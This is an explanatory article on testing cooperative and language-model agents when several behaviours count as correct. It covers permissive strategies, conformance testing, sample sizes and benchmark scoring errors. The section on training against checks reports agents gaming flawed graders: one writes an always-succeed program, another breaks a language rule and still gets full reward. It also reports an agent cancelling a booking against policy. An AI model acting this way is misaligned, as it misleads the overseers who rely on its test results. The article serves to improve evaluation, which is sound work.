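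Forbidding "stay" at random on 1% of the steps restores the guarantee, because the agent will then eventually have to leave. Any smaller share above zero also works, so no sound multi-strategy has the lowest penalty.

### Why "never" is easier to test than "eventually"

In *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015) call a strategy maximally permissive if it includes every strategy that meets the requirement. A requirement of the form "never do X" always has a maximally permissive strategy. To build it, the designer finds all the states from which the agent can avoid X for good, and permits every action that is sure to lead to another such state. Any other action could end in X, so the strategy excludes no acceptable action.

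"Eventually do Y" generally has no such set. Suppose the agent must eventually serve a soup, and waiting any finite number of steps first is acceptable. A set that included all these policies would always allow one more step of waiting, so it would also allow an agent that never serves. There are exceptions, such as when the agent cannot postpone Y.

Adding a deadline turns an "eventually" requirement into a "never" requirement. For example, "serve within 30 steps" means "never let 30 steps pass without serving", which does have a largest set. A longer deadline gives a larger set.

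Wen and colleagues measured the effect of the deadline in a three-by-three grid. A robot had to avoid another robot and keep returning to one of two corners, and a counter limited its moves between visits. It also learned to earn reward by standing diagonally next to the other robot, up to a limit of 10.

| Limit on the counter | Reward learned | Learning time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.74 | 10 s |
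| 4 | 8.09 | 10 s |
| 8 | 9.24 | 27 s |
| 20 | 9.86 | 276 s |

The version without a counter did worst. Its permitted actions depended only on the current state, so it couldn't permit a detour once and forbid it later. Among the versions with a counter, longer limits permitted more of the rewarding behaviour, but the gains became small. For a tester, a longer deadline reduces false failures but also lets slower agents pass.

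*Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) requires an agent to keep making progress if it keeps returning to places where it could, but sets no deadline. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026) extends the approach to games in which both players move at once, as they do in the kitchen.

No finite run can break this rule, because the agent could always make progress later. The rule is useful for designing agents, but a tester with 400 steps needs a version that an agent can break within those steps. For example, the tester could fail an agent the third time it walks away from the dishes empty-handed, unless its partner has given it a reason to.

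### Conformance testing

Software testers have long dealt with programs that may respond correctly in several ways. A natural check is whether everything the program does appears in the specification. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) points out that a program that does nothing passes this check, since it never does anything wrong.

Jan Tretmans's conformance relation, known as ioco, closes this gap by treating silence as a kind of output. After every history $h$ that the specification describes, whatever the program may do next must be among the outputs that the specification allows:

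$$\text{out}(\text{program after }h)\subseteq\text{out}(\text{specification after }h)$$

The program may be silent only where the specification allows silence. In the kitchen, the partner's actions are the inputs and the agent's actions are the outputs. The specification might allow the agent to wait while every pot is cooking, but not when a pot needs an onion and the partner has gone for a dish.

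The relation doesn't require the agent to show every allowed output, so an agent that always fetches dishes conforms wherever fetching a dish is allowed. It also doesn't cover histories that the specification leaves out. If the specification omits the case where a partner puts the dish back, the agent may do anything after the partner does so and still conform. This is a serious gap in a robustness test, which is meant to check how agents handle unusual partners.

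A tester also needs to know how long to wait before recording that an agent is silent. In *Time for Quiescence*, Brandán Briones, Gerhold and colleagues (2025) add a clock that restarts after every visible action, and they record silence when it reaches a chosen time $M$. They prove that adding the clock never changes a verdict, but they assume that every output arrives before $M$. A real agent may be slower, so a tester still has to choose $M$ carefully.

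The tester should count only events such as picking up, putting down and delivering as outputs that restart the clock. If every step also counted, an agent that steps back and forth would keep restarting the clock and go undetected. With steps excluded, that agent looks the same as one that stands still.

### How the acceptable set shrinks

The acceptable set should also take account of what the partner has done. One way is to start from whole courses of play. If $C$ contains every joint course that ends well before the deadline, the agent's acceptable actions after history $h$ are

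$$A_1(h)=\{a_1:\ \text{some course in }C\text{ begins with }h\text{ and continues with }a_1\}$$

Each step by either cook rules out some of the courses in $C$. $C$ already accounts for the deadline, because it excludes courses that waste too much time.

In the large kitchen from the onion-and-dish payoff table, the team has 50 steps left. If the onions are 11 steps to the left of the cooks and the dishes are 11 steps to the right, a cook who goes straight for an onion picks it up at step 12 and puts it in the pot at step 25. Collecting and serving the cooked soup take three steps, so the last onion has to be in the pot by step 27.

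At first, either cook can fetch the onion. If the partner takes one step towards the dishes, it can still turn back and get an onion into the pot at step 27. After a second step, the earliest it could do so is step 29, which is too late, so the agent fetches the onion in every course that remains in $C$. If the agent has also taken two steps towards the dishes, no courses remain and the team has failed.

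As with the two robots at the charging bays, the clash doesn't show which cook was at fault. Using a scripted partner that never changes its plan removes this doubt.

### Two tests that differ in one errand

The tester can run two tests in this kitchen that differ only in whether the partner walks straight to the dishes or straight to the onions. In both tests, the agent has to bring the object that the partner isn't fetching.

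The time limits can allow for a wrong guess at the first step, before the agent has seen the partner move. An agent that starts the wrong way and turns round at once picks up its onion at step 14, just in time. A dish can come about 20 steps after that without delaying the soup.

The table shows how often different agents would pass. The second column is for a single ambiguous test that accepts either object.

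| Agent | Either object accepted | Partner fetches a dish | Partner fetches an onion | Passes both tests in the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fetches an onion | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin once and sticks to the result | 100% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Copies its partner | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Does the other job | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The pair of tests can distinguish an agent that always does the right job from one that always does the wrong one, which the ambiguous test can't. As with the paired tests for memory, an agent that ignores the difference between the two tests has the same probability $p$ of fetching an onion in both, so it passes both with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most one quarter. Knott and colleagues' clear test, in which the partner already holds a dish, is like half of this pair, and an agent that always fetches onions would also pass it.

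Two ideas from Betten and colleagues would make the pair of tests more reliable. Each of their test cases consists of a starting state and a key that fixes every random event in the simulation. Using the same key for both tests leaves the partner's errand as the only difference. Betten and colleagues also keep a test only if at least one policy has passed it, because a test that no policy can pass shows nothing about the agent. For the pair, a single policy has to pass both tests. If one policy passes one test by always fetching onions and another policy passes the other by always fetching dishes, that doesn't show that an agent can notice its partner's choice in time.

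The two tests barely check how the agent behaves before its partner commits. An agent that stands still until its partner moves passes both tests, but two copies of it would wait forever. Qi and colleagues describe a related problem with what they call reactive strategies, which choose an action in response to the partner's. If both robots in the charging-bay example use reactive strategies, either good outcome is consistent with those strategies, but the robots have no way to reach one. The adaptive strategy from the narrow-lane simulation solves this by reserving a short period before each decision in which the robots can respond to each other's leanings.

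A tester can add a third test in which the partner waits until the agent has taken two steps towards one object, then goes for the other. The agent passes if it picks up either object in time, so an agent that only follows will fail. The time limit should allow for a short pause, since watching the partner for a moment is often sensible.

None of these tests shows what happens when both sides adapt. Two agents that each switch to the job their partner isn't doing might keep switching together, like two people who repeatedly step the same way in a corridor. To find out, the tester has to pair the agent with a copy of itself or with another adaptive agent.

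### How many runs a test needs

Many agents choose partly at random, so one run shows little. If an agent passes a share $p$ of $n$ independent runs, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 50 runs, the number Knott and colleagues used, and a pass rate of 80%, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points. The agent's true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 91%. If a second agent passes 70% of its 50 runs, the 10-point gap between the two agents has a standard error of 8.6 points, so it could well be due to chance. Reducing the first agent's standard error to 2 points would take 400 runs.

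A perfect score does not rule out occasional failures. An agent that fails 5% of the time has about an 8% chance of passing all 50 runs ($0.95^{50}\approx0.08$).

Betten and colleagues reduce the randomness by always taking the policy's most likely action. This makes failures easy to reproduce, but it can hide how the agent behaves in use. For example, an agent that chooses the onion 51% of the time would appear to choose it every time.

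The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, and repeated runs from the same starting position may not be. Suppose a tester uses ten starting positions with five runs each, and the agent always passes from eight of them and never from the other two. The 50 runs then provide only ten separate pieces of evidence. The 80% pass rate has a standard error of 12.6 points as an estimate for other starting positions of the same kind. One run from each of 50 different positions would give a better estimate.

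Knott and colleagues calculated their error bars across five random seeds, so the bars show how much results vary between agents trained by the same method. Someone who plans to use one particular agent needs the figures for that agent.

### Recording which behaviour the agent chose

A pass rate doesn't show which of the acceptable behaviours the agent chose. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates outcome consistency (whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail) from trajectory consistency (whether the agent acts similarly in each run). *Defining AI Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction. The first paper measures trajectory consistency by how often the agent takes each action and in what order. Order matters in a kitchen task because action counts alone would barely distinguish an agent that brings an onion and then a dish from one that brings the dish first.

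*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* treats varied behaviour as a drawback, partly because it makes agents harder to audit, but some variation is desirable in a cooperative agent. A responsive agent should choose differently in the two tests of a pair, so the tester should measure consistency separately for each thing the partner does.

Huo and colleagues call for "distributional assertions", which set requirements for many runs taken together. For instance, a tester could require the agent to bring the onion in at least 90% of the runs in which the partner goes for a dish. The threshold has to allow for sampling error. With 50 such runs, an agent whose true rate is exactly 90% would miss this target 38% of the time.

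Recording the agent's choice is useful even when every choice passes. Suppose two agents always pass the ambiguous test, but one always fetches the dish and the other fetches it half the time. The tester can use the recorded choices to work out how often each agent would clash with a given partner. If the record contained only passes and failures, the tester would have to run the games again.

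## How tests pass bad agents and fail good ones

Even a careful list of acceptable behaviours can contain mistakes, and researchers have begun to measure how often these mistakes change whether an agent passes. Most of the evidence comes from language-model agents that serve customers or operate computers. Testing these agents raises the same problem as testing a kitchen agent, because there is often more than one good way to do the job.

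### Passing by doing nothing

τ-bench, a benchmark from the company Sierra, tests agents on customer service. A language model plays the customer, and the agent looks up and changes records in a database while following a written policy. Afterwards, a program compares the database with the state it should be in.

In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the database should stay as it was. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent that only returns empty responses passes all of these tasks. It therefore scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In the retail tasks, the empty-response agent scores only 6%, because fewer of them call for a refusal.

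A program that checks only what an agent changed gives the same result for an agent that read the policy and refused as for one that never started. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in SafeActBench, a set of 656 cases. In 175 of them, the agent should change nothing, but it passes only if it first looks up the facts that justify stopping, so an agent that did nothing would pass none of these cases. The best of ten agents passed 72.6% of them.

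In a kitchen task, an agent that waits because its partner is bringing the last onion looks, for a few steps, just like one that has stopped working. A tester can tell them apart by running a second test in which the partner goes elsewhere.

A test that accepts several outcomes can also fail because the check for one of them is too loose. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can break into websites, and it passes an agent that achieves any of several attacks. One of these makes the database pause if a guess about its contents is right. The test checked for this attack by searching the database log for the command SLEEP, so an agent could pass by putting SLEEP anywhere in a query, even if the command never ran. Zhu and colleagues found that this loose check inflated success rates by 32.5 percentage points.

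### Failing for a different solution

*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a correct repair that failed its test. An agent had to fix a text-processing program that should keep only spaces and the letters a to z. The repaired program's output was exactly right, but the check also searched the code for the text "is_alphabetic", which was only one way to meet the requirement. The agent had used the function "is_ascii_alphabetic", which fits the instruction at least as well, and it got no credit.

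In OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer, each task has its own hand-written checking script. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang et al., 2026) argues that such scripts misjudge tasks with several valid solutions. It uses a second agent as the checker. This agent looks at screenshots of the run and, if these aren't enough, runs commands or opens programs to see whether the job is done. It doesn't need a list of solutions, but it also makes mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a success rate of 83.1% as a checker on OSWorld, compared with 55.9% when it did the tasks itself.

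Zhu and colleagues measured a related fault in OSWorld. Of its 46 web browser tasks, 13 had stopped working because the scripts expected website layouts or addresses that had since changed. This lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points. Rigid scripts can therefore lower scores substantially, but this figure doesn't measure how often they reject a valid alternative.

SafeActBench accepts actions in any order unless one depends on another. For example, if a message to a customer must quote a refund number, the refund has to come first. Lin and colleagues ran a reference solution for every case through the checking program, and all 656 passed. They also had people audit the cases and the program. The reference solutions alone are limited evidence that the program accepts every valid order, because each one tests only one order. If a case has three valid orders and the program wrongly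 rejects two of them, the reference solution can still pass.

### When the user acts too

The customer in τ-bench can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a telecom section in which the customer also has to operate a simulated phone. For example, the agent can look up the account and switch on roaming, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode. The agent therefore has to find the fault and talk the customer through the repair.

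A program builds each task from small faults. Each fault comes with a function that causes it, the actions that repair it, and a condition that must hold at the end, such as "the phone has service". Only these final conditions decide whether the agent passes, so it can make the repairs in any order that works. The program also confirms that the task remains unsolved until every repair is complete, so the starting state never counts as success, as it could in the airline tasks.

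Barres and colleagues also tested agents that operated the phone themselves. Success rates were about 20 percentage points higher than when the agent had to guide a user. The models date from early 2025, so the gap may be different now, but the comparison separates difficulty with the repair itself from difficulty guiding the user.

A simulated partner can also cause false failures. The simulated user had an error rate of 16% in the telecom tasks, including 6% critical errors, compared with 40% in τ-bench's retail tasks, including 12% critical errors. If a partner's mistakes ruin 6% of conversations, even a perfect agent can't score above 94%.

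The telecom tasks are closer to a shared kitchen than the airline tasks are, but the agent and the user still take turns, and the user mostly follows instructions. In a kitchen, two cooks choose at the same moment, and each may have its own plan. The telecom tasks therefore can't reproduce the clash in which both cooks set off for a dish. Idle agents, loose entries and missing solutions can spoil a kitchen test too, but the error rates depend on the tasks. A kitchen test that judges each cook separately would also produce false passes that none of these studies could detect.

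### Four ways to score the same conversations

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, November 2026) compares four ways of scoring τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks, in which the user has no tools. It covers 2,160 conversations, with three runs of each combination of 90 tasks, two agent models and four safeguard settings.

The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database and the required actions with an answer key. A model judge, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the conversation and decides whether the agent succeeded. A second version of the judge also gets the policy document. The last method is a simple rule that checks whether the task required a database change and whether the agent made one.

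Two people labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any of these verdicts. They judged whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had followed the policy, and whether it had been right to change the data or leave it unchanged. Working separately, they agreed 84% of the time on how the request was handled and 75% on the decision about the data. They agreed on policy only 65% of the time, which rose to 74% after they met to clarify the criteria. They settled the remaining differences together. One was Im and the other was a colleague, so they were less independent than outside reviewers would have been.

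The table compares each method with the human labels for the first question. Im weighted the results to represent all 2,160 conversations.

| Scoring method | Agrees with people | Wrongly passes | Wrongly fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own scoring | 81.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| Simple rule | 76.6% | 21.6% | 1.9% |
| Model judge with policy | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0.0% |
| Model judge | 58.4% | 39.9% | 1.8% |

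The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it scored a conversation twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time. A tester who checked the judge only by rerunning it would have found almost nothing wrong.

In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent made a change it should have refused. For example, one agent cancelled an airline reservation against the policy and ended the conversation politely. Both versions of the judge passed all 11, whereas the benchmark's scoring and the simple rule failed them all.

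The simple rule doesn't check what the agent changed. It missed 29 of the 53 conversations in which people thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data. In 25 of those, the agent needed to make a change and did, but got the content or timing wrong. A kitchen test that only checks whether the agent brought something to the pot would miss the same kinds of mistakes.

A check can also reject a good action because it uses too little of the history. In one of Im's safeguards, a model had to approve each change before the agent made it, but received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one case, the status of an order began at character 950, so the model rejected a valid change five times and the conversation ended without the change being made. Likewise, a kitchen tester who keeps only the last few steps could fail an agent for leaving the dishes to a partner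 who had picked one up before those steps.

### Defects planted in scoring code

The program that applies the acceptable set may have bugs even when the set is right. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (October 2026), Chen planted defects in scoring code and counted how many a set of eight checks caught. Some checks look for side effects, such as a verdict that changes with the order in which the program scores the runs. Others use runs whose correct verdict is known. A run in which the agent achieves nothing must fail, while the reference solution must pass, and so must a correct answer with a different accepted spelling.

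Chen wrote 21 defective versions of the code, covering seven types of fault, and tried each in τ-bench's retail section, its airline section and an artificial task. Of the 63 combinations, 57 showed a detectable difference in behavior from the original code, and the checks caught 54 of these. The three misses were the same version in each setting, one that hides errors arising inside the scoring code.

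Because Chen chose the defects, the result doesn't show what share of unknown faults the checks would catch. The checks also missed a fault that wasn't among those Chen chose, in which the code accepts a wrong number that contains the right one, such as 120 when the answer is 12. The type of defect most relevant to an acceptable set made the code reject correct answers that were written differently. Only the check with an alternative spelling caught it, so a tester who tried only the reference solution would have missed it.

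Chen also measured the effect of a real defect in τ-bench's scoring code. To work out the right answer, the code resets the database and carries out the reference solution in it, but then fails to restore the agent's version. The first score is unaffected, but Chen's program scored each conversation again after it had ended, so the second score compared the reference solution with itself. Replaying the agents' recorded actions in a clean database lowered the overall success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%.

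| Agent | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

After the defect was corrected, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place to third. Its original lead was too small to be meaningful, but it now trailed Qwen3.7-Plus by 8.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 15.6), so the defect had hidden a real difference between the two agents on these tasks.

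### How one missing style reverses a ranking

A ranking can be wrong even when the code works. Suppose an onion has to reach a pot in the Counter Circuit kitchen within a time limit. The agent can carry it around the counter or put it on the counter for a partner on the other side. A tester runs two agents 100 times each, with a partner who always picks up what the agent puts down.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
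|---|---|---|
| Carries the onion to the pot in time | 80 runs | 30 runs |
| Passes the onion over the counter in time | 0 runs | 65 runs |
| Onion arrives late or never | 20 runs | 5 runs |
| **Pass rate if both styles count** | **80%** | **95%** |
| **Pass rate if only carrying counts** | **80%** | **30%** |

Agent B gets the onion there more often, but a tester who forgot about passing would rank it 50 points behind. Running the test 10,000 times would only make the tester more confident in the wrong ranking, because the error isn't due to chance.

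Let $g$ be the share of an agent's runs that are good, and $m$ the share that are good but use the missing style. The agent's measured pass rate is then $g-m$, so B falls behind A when

$$m_B-m_A>g_B-g_A$$

In this example, the right-hand side is 15 points. Agent B would have lost its lead if it had passed the onion over the counter in just 16 of its 95 good runs.

The tester can find the mistake by looking at runs that failed the test even though the onion arrived in time. These runs all come from agent B and show the same behaviour.

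### Strict and lenient sets

Adding "puts the onion on the counter" to the set of accepted actions corrects B's score, but it also passes an agent that leaves onions where nobody can reach them. The tester can accept the action only if the partner picks up the onion in time, but then a slow partner could make a good agent fail. Making the set stricter tends to reduce false passes but increase false failures.

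If a test wrongly fails a share $\alpha$ of good runs and wrongly passes a share $\beta$ of bad ones, an agent with a share $g$ of good runs gets a pass rate of

$$g(1-\alpha)+(1-g)\beta$$

When two agents have the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, a true gap of $\Delta$ between them is measured as $(1-\alpha-\beta)\Delta$. Equal error rates therefore shrink the gap but keep the order, as long as $\alpha+\beta$ is below 1. The ranking of A and B reversed because the missing style affected only B, so $\alpha$ was 68% for B and zero for A.

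Im's figures show how much scoring errors can shrink the measured gap between two agents. People judged that the agent had handled the request correctly in an estimated 56.8% of conversations. Based on that estimate, the benchmark's own scoring failed about 20% of the good conversations and passed 16% of the bad ones, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as 6.4. The model judge without the policy failed only 3% of the good conversations but passed 92% of the bad ones. It would shrink the same gap to 0.4 points, making a good agent almost impossible to tell from a bad one.

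Whether false passes or false failures distort a score more depends on how good the agent is. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 20%. For an agent with 20% good runs, false passes add 16 points and false failures remove 4. For an agent with 95% good runs, false passes add 1 point and false failures remove 19. As agents improve, a lenient set that worked well enough for weak agents may still work, but a set with gaps becomes a bigger problem.

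Giving a judge more information can make it stricter without making it more accurate. Im also tried a stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the policy document, it passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes and failed 11 of the 55 conversations that people considered fully correct. With the policy, it failed all 11 forbidden changes but also 40 of the 55 correct conversations.

A tester can use a third verdict, "unknown", for runs that don't clearly pass or fail. Chen describes an audit by Gao and Zhou (2026) that does this and reports the score as a range. If 60 runs out of 100 pass, 25 fail and 15 are unclear, the pass rate is between 60% and 75%. If two agents' ranges overlap, a tester would need to look at the unclear runs before ranking the agents. When an action could hurt someone, it makes sense to use the lower end of the range.

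### Training on the check

Developers often use a check as a reward in training, and its mistakes then change how the agent behaves. One example is the driving model in *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025). It first learned to predict the paths of recorded drivers. The researchers then trained it on 479 scenes from Waymo's dataset, using the Rater Feedback Score as the reward. This score compares a path with three that people have rated. For each scene, the model produced eight paths, and training made the ones that scored above the group's average more likely.

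Poutine's score on the hidden test rose from 7.91 to 7.99, and it came first in Waymo's 2025 competition. The gain of 0.08 is only slightly larger than the 0.05 gap Li and colleagues found between two copies of their own driving model trained from different random seeds. In a separate experiment, training on 416 of the scenes also raised the score on the other 63, so the model hadn't simply memorised the rated paths. But because the same score served as both reward and test, these results don't show whether the model drives better or just matches the kinds of path that raters see more closely.

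On the public validation scenes, the model scored 8.12 even before this last stage, while the recorded drivers scored 8.13. This is weak evidence that the model drove as well as they did, because the score may be too coarse to show a difference.

Suppose seven of the model's eight paths score 8, and the eighth, a good manoeuvre unlike any of the rated paths, gets the minimum of 4. The average is 7.5, so the eighth path is 3.5 below average and training makes that manoeuvre less likely. In the kitchen example, training on the set that omits passing would push agent B towards carrying every onion, which is slower in Counter Circuit.

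Xu and colleagues consider this kind of training most effective when the reward matches the evaluation metric. They contrast Poutine with AutoVLA, which used distance error as its reward and gained less. But when the reward and metric match, a flaw in the metric is harder to notice because it raises both the reward and the test result.

Yao and colleagues studied terminal agents, which work by typing commands into a computer. These agents learned from flawed checks in a more obvious way. In one task, an agent had to work out how an old program compared software version numbers and write a replacement. The check compared the replacement with the old program, which was broken and reported success for every input. The agent noticed this, wrote a program that always reports success, and received the full reward.

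In another task, the instructions required a program in C++. The agent's C++ program kept timing out, so the agent computed the answer in Python, which the instructions forbade. The check gave full reward because it found a C++ program and a correct answer, but it didn't test whether the program had produced the answer. Similarly, a check that only confirms that soup was served and that the agent was near the pot can credit the agent with someone else's work.

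Such faults may be common. Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 inspect a public collection of more than 14,000 training tasks. It found only 35.8% free of defects and judged the check too weak in 40.4%. Agents trained with the researchers' method, which filters out flawed tasks, did better than agents trained on a random sample of the same size. The method also penalises repeated commands, so filtering may not explain the whole difference.

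A developer who trains an agent on a set of acceptable actions should use a different test for the final evaluation, such as games with people or new partners. If the training score rises but the final test score doesn't, the agent has probably learned to exploit gaps in the set.

### Validating the set

Before using a set, the tester can run it on behaviour whose right verdict is already known. Chen's known-answer checks do this for customer service. A kitchen version also has to vary the partner:

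| Behaviour | Right verdict | What a wrong verdict reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does nothing and its partner does all the work | Fail | The test credits the agent with its partner's work |
| The agent leaves an onion where its partner can't reach it | Fail | An entry lacks a condition |
| The agent uses a known good style with a partner it suits | Pass | The style is missing |
| The agent uses the same style after its partner has clearly chosen a clashing one | Fail | The set ignores the partner |
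| The agent changes its plan because of what its partner does | Pass | The set demands too much commitment |

The third row needs a run for every style the tester knows, since a single reference solution covers only one. The bad examples should look as much like good ones as possible. An agent that brings an unneeded dish tests the set better than one that never moves, because the motionless agent is easy to catch.

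Zhu and colleagues include a similar demand in their checklist for benchmark designers. The answer key should contain every final state that a successful agent could reach, and the test should also check parts of the world that the agent had no reason to change. In a kitchen, checking those other parts would catch an agent that delivers a soup but leaves the counters so full that its partner can't work. Listing every successful final state is harder, because nobody can be sure of having thought of every good way for two cooks to share a job.

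Independent reviewers can find some of what the tester missed. They should watch a random sample of both passed and failed runs, including what the partner did, without knowing the verdicts. Reviewing only failures can't reveal a false pass. The sample has to be fairly large. If 5% of the failed runs were actually good, a random sample of 60 failed runs would include none of them about 5% of the time.

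A reviewer's approval of a task is weaker evidence than an objection, because a reviewer who objects can usually point to the fault, while one who approves may have missed it. Yao and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, review 120 of their training tasks without seeing the first model's verdicts. It agreed with the first model on 94 of the 105 tasks marked defective, but on only 6 of the 15 marked clean.

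When an agent shows a good behaviour that the test doesn't cover, the tester should add it with the conditions that make it good, run the known examples again, and rescore every agent from its stored runs. Rescoring only the agent that showed the behaviour would make its score impossible to compare with the others. Reviewers should also sample failures from every agent in the comparison, because developers who review only their own agent's failures will add the styles that their agent uses and leave out those of its rivals.
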